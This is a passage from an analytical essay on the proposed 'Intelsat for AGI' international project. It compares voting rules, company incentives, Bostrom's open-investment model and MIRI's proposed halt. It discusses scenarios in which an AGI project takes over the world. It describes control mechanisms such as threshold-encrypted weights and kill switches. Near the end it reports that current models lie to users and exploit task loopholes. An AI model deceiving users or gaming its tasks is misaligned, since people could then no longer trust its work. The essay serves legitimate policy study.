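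All this assumes that only voting shares count towards the total. MacAskill's summary says that the United States gets 52% of the votes, so he may intend to count every share. In that case, if companies bought the whole 23% and the 10% didn't vote, only 67% of all shares could be used to vote and a major decision would need 66.7% of all shares, so almost any founder could block it. A real treaty would have to specify whether non-voting shares count.

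However the votes are counted, the requirement for six of the nine founders to agree is the more dependable check. Any four founders, such as the four English-speaking partners or the four chip countries, could together block a major decision.

But MacAskill's draft treaty omits the founder requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could therefore rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main note includes the requirement twice, but it removes most of what the allies would get from the deal.

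Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The list of major decisions also omits approval of training runs, so an ordinary majority would be enough, and the United States could approve its own companies' requests. The requirement would therefore be a smaller sacrifice than it appears for the country with the leading AI companies. The United States would mainly give up the power to act alone on major decisions, a large share of the profits, and half of the project's computing power, which would be on other founders' territory.

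### If the project became a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why these voting rules might matter far beyond AI policy. It assumes that developers can solve alignment, meaning they can get an AI to pursue the goals they choose. The project's governing board would be the obvious body to choose those goals. If a large intelligence explosion followed, AGI would soon lead to AI far more capable than people. The project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. In that case, whoever controlled the board would in effect decide what happened to the world.

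Forethought considers this plausible enough to plan for, but doesn't claim that it will happen. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because the company's own government could take it over. A single government would face no such limit at home, but other countries might threaten war or a chip cut-off to get access to the model. A coalition would be harder to threaten, because it would be stronger and could include the entire chip supply chain. A joint project would therefore need strong internal checks to make up for the weaker external ones. If the internal checks failed, the world could be worse off than with several rival projects.

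Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project governed by all countries, partly because the United States would never accept the latter. It also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million represented increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going on to eight billion adds only one or two more. In this argument, Forethought treats representation as a matter of numbers and moral variety, and says little about whether the people left out would accept the result.

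A further argument comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the share was 31%, which is much lower but still concerning.

The coalition's terms would be interim, because designing a world government is very hard and people could do it better later with AI's help. Votes would be weighted, because equal votes would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the American voting power per person. The weights would be fixed, because otherwise a country might gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought accepts that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion over time.

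A footnote in the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a rough estimate of the value of having several governments in charge. It assumes that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance falls to 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 4% for two leaders and 0.16% for four.

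When the model is applied to Intelsat for AGI, the result depends heavily on the founder requirement. Under that requirement, the American leader and at least five of the other eight leaders would all need such ambitions, and the probability of that is about 0.2%. If the requirement were dropped and the United States held two-thirds of the votes, the American leader alone would be enough, and the probability would go back to 20%.

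These low numbers come from treating the leaders' ambitions as independent, but political movements spread across borders, and a powerful government can pressure its allies. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a worldwide authoritarian turn, in which each leader has an 80% chance of such ambitions, and that otherwise the chance is about 13%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the probability that the American leader and five others share the ambition rises from 0.2% to about 7.6%. A coalition still helps in this example, but much less than it would if the leaders' ambitions were independent.

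MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If the explosion is muted, the first project to build AGI is much less likely to end up ruling the world, and the United States has less reason to accept foreign control over that project.

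## Whether companies would accept the deal and governments keep it

Even if the US government wanted to share control of AGI, it doesn't own the technology. In the 1960s, the Defense Department and NASA had developed much of the early satellite technology, and the government had a monopoly on American launchers. European governments were also heavily involved in satellite research. By contrast, as Hadshar and MacAskill point out in Forethought's 2025 report, companies lead AGI development and own almost all the GPUs, the specialised chips it runs on. Governments had also treated communications networks as strategic assets for at least half a century before Intelsat, whereas in early 2025 they had been seriously involved in AGI regulation for perhaps a year or two.

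Hadshar and MacAskill expect governments to become more involved because AGI may need more money and energy than companies can find, it matters for military and foreign policy, it may be dangerous, and one company may come to dominate the market. They don't know how soon this will happen or whether it will be enough to make a joint project feasible.

So far companies have raised the money themselves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that the very largest companies might manage a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but that a trillion-dollar project would probably need a state. If training runs become as expensive as MacAskill expects, the argument about money could prove right by the end of the decade. Security concerns have already brought some government involvement. The United States has required licences to export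 advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and six companies agreed to internal controls and audits in the White House accord of September 2026. But the export rules only restrict who can buy the chips, the accord is voluntary, and neither changes who owns the technology.

### What the companies would lose

Under the plan in Forethought's 2026 note, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. MacAskill hopes much larger training runs would attract them. But the project would own the resulting models, and a two-thirds vote would decide whether any company could sell them. A company without a contract would have to give up frontier AI development, though it could buy non-voting shares in the project. Congress offered the telephone and telegraph companies more in 1962, when it gave them half of COMSAT's shares and six of its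 fifteen board seats.

Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. Technology companies also make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so cutting them out of the profits from AI could damage the whole stock market. MacAskill's plan stops short of nationalisation, but a company that lost the contract might see little difference. The plan does allow for hiring all the leading companies, which would reduce the opposition.

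### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that would leave companies in charge. One or more companies would build AGI under their government's rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom expects political and business elites who own shares to defend those promises.

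A company can spread ownership widely without spreading control as widely. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or for key founders. If 1% of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely.

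Bostrom considers open global investment more practical than Intelsat for AGI, especially if AGI is near. It relies on existing company law, so nobody has to wait for a treaty, and private investors can supply the money. Today's AI companies would probably prefer it to working as contractors. An online guide to the proposal rates these companies' openness to Intelsat for AGI as "low" and their openness to open global investment as medium or medium-high. It estimates that Intelsat for AGI would take years to set up and open global investment would take months. Many of the guide's ratings are its compilers' own judgement, so they add little independent evidence, although the estimate for Intelsat for AGI does fit the two years between the original Intelsat's 1962 law and 1964 signing.

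The comparison makes Bostrom's model look somewhat better than it is. His model could start quickly because, as he says, the status quo is already roughly like it. But with several companies competing, nobody would have the monopoly that MacAskill wants, which would allow the project to slow down at dangerous moments. Bostrom also describes a version with a single company, which the government could help by holding back its competitors or letting it buy them. Those competitors would have about as much reason to fight this as to fight Intelsat for AGI. Bostrom treats private investment as a key difference between the two models, but MacAskill's later design narrows that difference by offering companies and individuals up to 23% of the equity.

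Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a purely American project. He compares them using the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90–0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. If each country's people own its stake equally, Intelsat for AGI scores lower than either by the same method. It scores about 0.60 if other countries buy the 23% in proportion to their populations, and about 0.86 if a few rich investors buy it all.

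Bostrom accepts that some countries might prefer Intelsat for AGI. A partnership of governments could seem more legitimate than an American company, and its members might avoid American tax on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own AI projects in favour of a joint one, though Bostrom thinks that prospect is remote.

### Military use and the spread of the technology

American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems, and sharing AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hadshar and MacAskill propose limiting the membership and perhaps giving only the founders full access. They expect the fewest problems if all the members belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MacAskill's proposed founders also include four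 countries outside the alliance that are part of the chip supply chain. He seems to have accepted a greater risk of leaks in return for a more secure supply of chips.

One reader of the 2025 report objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Hadshar replied that some spread might be good because it would make power less concentrated. To limit further spread, the project could admit few members, require strong security from its contractors and share less technical information than Intelsat did. Countries in the project would also have less reason to develop their own frontier AI, which they might release openly.

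This last point is probably the best reply, since one well-guarded joint project may leak less than several national ones. It is less convincing if the alternative is a single American project. MacAskill himself lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more countries.

AI companies also need much better security. Belfield uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024, no company had reached the third level, which is enough to stop criminal groups and disloyal staff. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth. Employees might have to accept intrusive vetting, ask permission to travel and work without their phones in small, windowless rooms. Belfield would put all the data centres in the United States, under the protection of its security services. MacAskill would put half of the computing power in other countries, partly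 so that the United States couldn't easily seize all of it, but each foreign site would give spies another target.

### Limits on training outside the project

Companies publish little about their training, so it is hard to check whether today's best models exceed the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in Forethought's draft treaty. Judging by Belfield's figures, they seem to be close. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Belfield thought a further 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030. If growth on that scale were steady, the largest training run would pass 10<sup>27</sup> in about 2026.

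A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. The number of operations needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025). At that rate, in three years about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would achieve what 10<sup>27</sup> achieves now. The project could lower the limit to keep up.

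It would struggle to do so in the intelligence explosion that MacAskill describes, in which efficiency could rise 100,000-fold within a year. Then 10<sup>22</sup> operations would be enough, and sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do them in a few weeks. Outsiders would still have to learn the new methods, so the limit would then depend largely on how well the project kept its research secret.

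Non-members that respected the limit on training would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only full members could buy the best chips, and a country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. These terms could be attractive to a small country with no chance of building AGI. But China would have to give up frontier training in exchange for less than 1% of the equity and promises from its main rival.

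The United States used its control of rockets to protect Intelsat in a similar way. Forethought's chronology describes a 1965 policy as a ban on American launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites. The 1967 revision, which appears with The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), was more flexible. It let officials refuse launches and critical technology if they judged that the recipient would undermine the single global system. They decided case by case and didn't have to accept the recipient's assurances about its intentions.

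This worked for a while, because Western Europe had no suitable launcher. France and Germany got an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, after they confirmed that it was experimental. But Symphonie's directors had interpreted the American conditions as a refusal to launch commercial satellites. That was one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later won most of the commercial launch market. A ban on AI-related trade could likewise push China to build whatever it couldn't buy. And while the launch policy restrained only other countries, Intelsat for AGI would have to restrain the United States as well.

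### What would bind the leading country

In 2025, Hadshar and MacAskill left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive lead. In his 2026 plan, MacAskill proposes technical means of enforcement. For example, the project would, if feasible, encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them.

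One possible method is Shamir's secret sharing, mentioned in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026). It can hide the encryption key, *s*, in a curve. With a threshold of six, the curve is *y* = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>, where the other coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but five leave every value of *s* equally possible.

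This protects the stored weights, but a data centre would normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so an American government that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy.

Kill switches are meant to deal with that danger. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to them, though MacAskill doesn't specify how many would have to agree before a data centre shut down. Bostrom describes a system that could settle this, in which each country would regularly send a signed message and the data centres would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages.

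MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half. On Belfield's trend, the largest training runs double in size about every six months, so losing half the chips would set the United States back by roughly six months. The delay could matter a great deal in a close race, but much less if the United States already had a decisive lead.

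Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that great powers unable to halt each other's AI would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is especially valuable to a country that still gains from trade, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would gain much from trading with countries that lack it. That doubt is a particular problem for Intelsat for AGI, because MacAskill defines AGI as doing nearly all useful work more cheaply than people. A country with AGI might still want raw materials or chips from abroad but would have little need for foreign labour.

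MacAskill's draft treaty also has no clause on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally could not leave without the others' consent, unless the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it. For agreements that limit AI, Finke recommends a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A similar clause in Intelsat for AGI would at least give the allies warning that they might soon need their kill switches. But a government planning to seize the project might not give notice, so the technical controls would have to be in place well before AGI, while the United States still needed its partners.

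### An allied partnership or a halt

Belfield's own proposal would ask less of the United States. The American government, its allies and private companies would jointly fund frontier AI, and the companies could profit from it. Allies would probably be consulted but have no formal say in decisions, so their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from the threat to leave. Belfield prefers to compare the project to the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at three levels, based partly on how much they paid. That programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

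American companies and officials would probably accept this more readily than Intelsat for AGI, but it would do little to protect allies from a United States that no longer needed them. Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than a private or national one, but first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness.

MIRI proposes halting the race. The United States and China would lead an agreement that banned training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and required approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each used several times the training computation the ban would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods. This would address the main weakness of a fixed limit but be far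 more intrusive.

This agreement would be easier to enforce than Intelsat for AGI in one respect, because the United States and China could each threaten to restart development if the other cheated. Most of America's partners in Intelsat for AGI would have no comparable AI programme to restart. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. They might allow a globally monitored project to continue development after years of success in alignment research.

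### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill hesitates about an international project mainly because it would be a very unusual way to govern a technology, could be bureaucratic and make worse decisions, and could concentrate power. The alternative he has in mind is well-regulated private development, which is fairly close to what Bostrom proposes.

MacAskill's growing confidence that commercial incentives will solve alignment weakens the case for a monopoly in particular. If customers will pay only for AI that does what they want, companies have their own reason to get alignment right, and it matters less whether a single project can slow everything down. Scher and colleagues are much more pessimistic, noting that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Companies already had commercial reasons to fix those faults, so the fact that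 the faults persist is some evidence against MacAskill's newer view.
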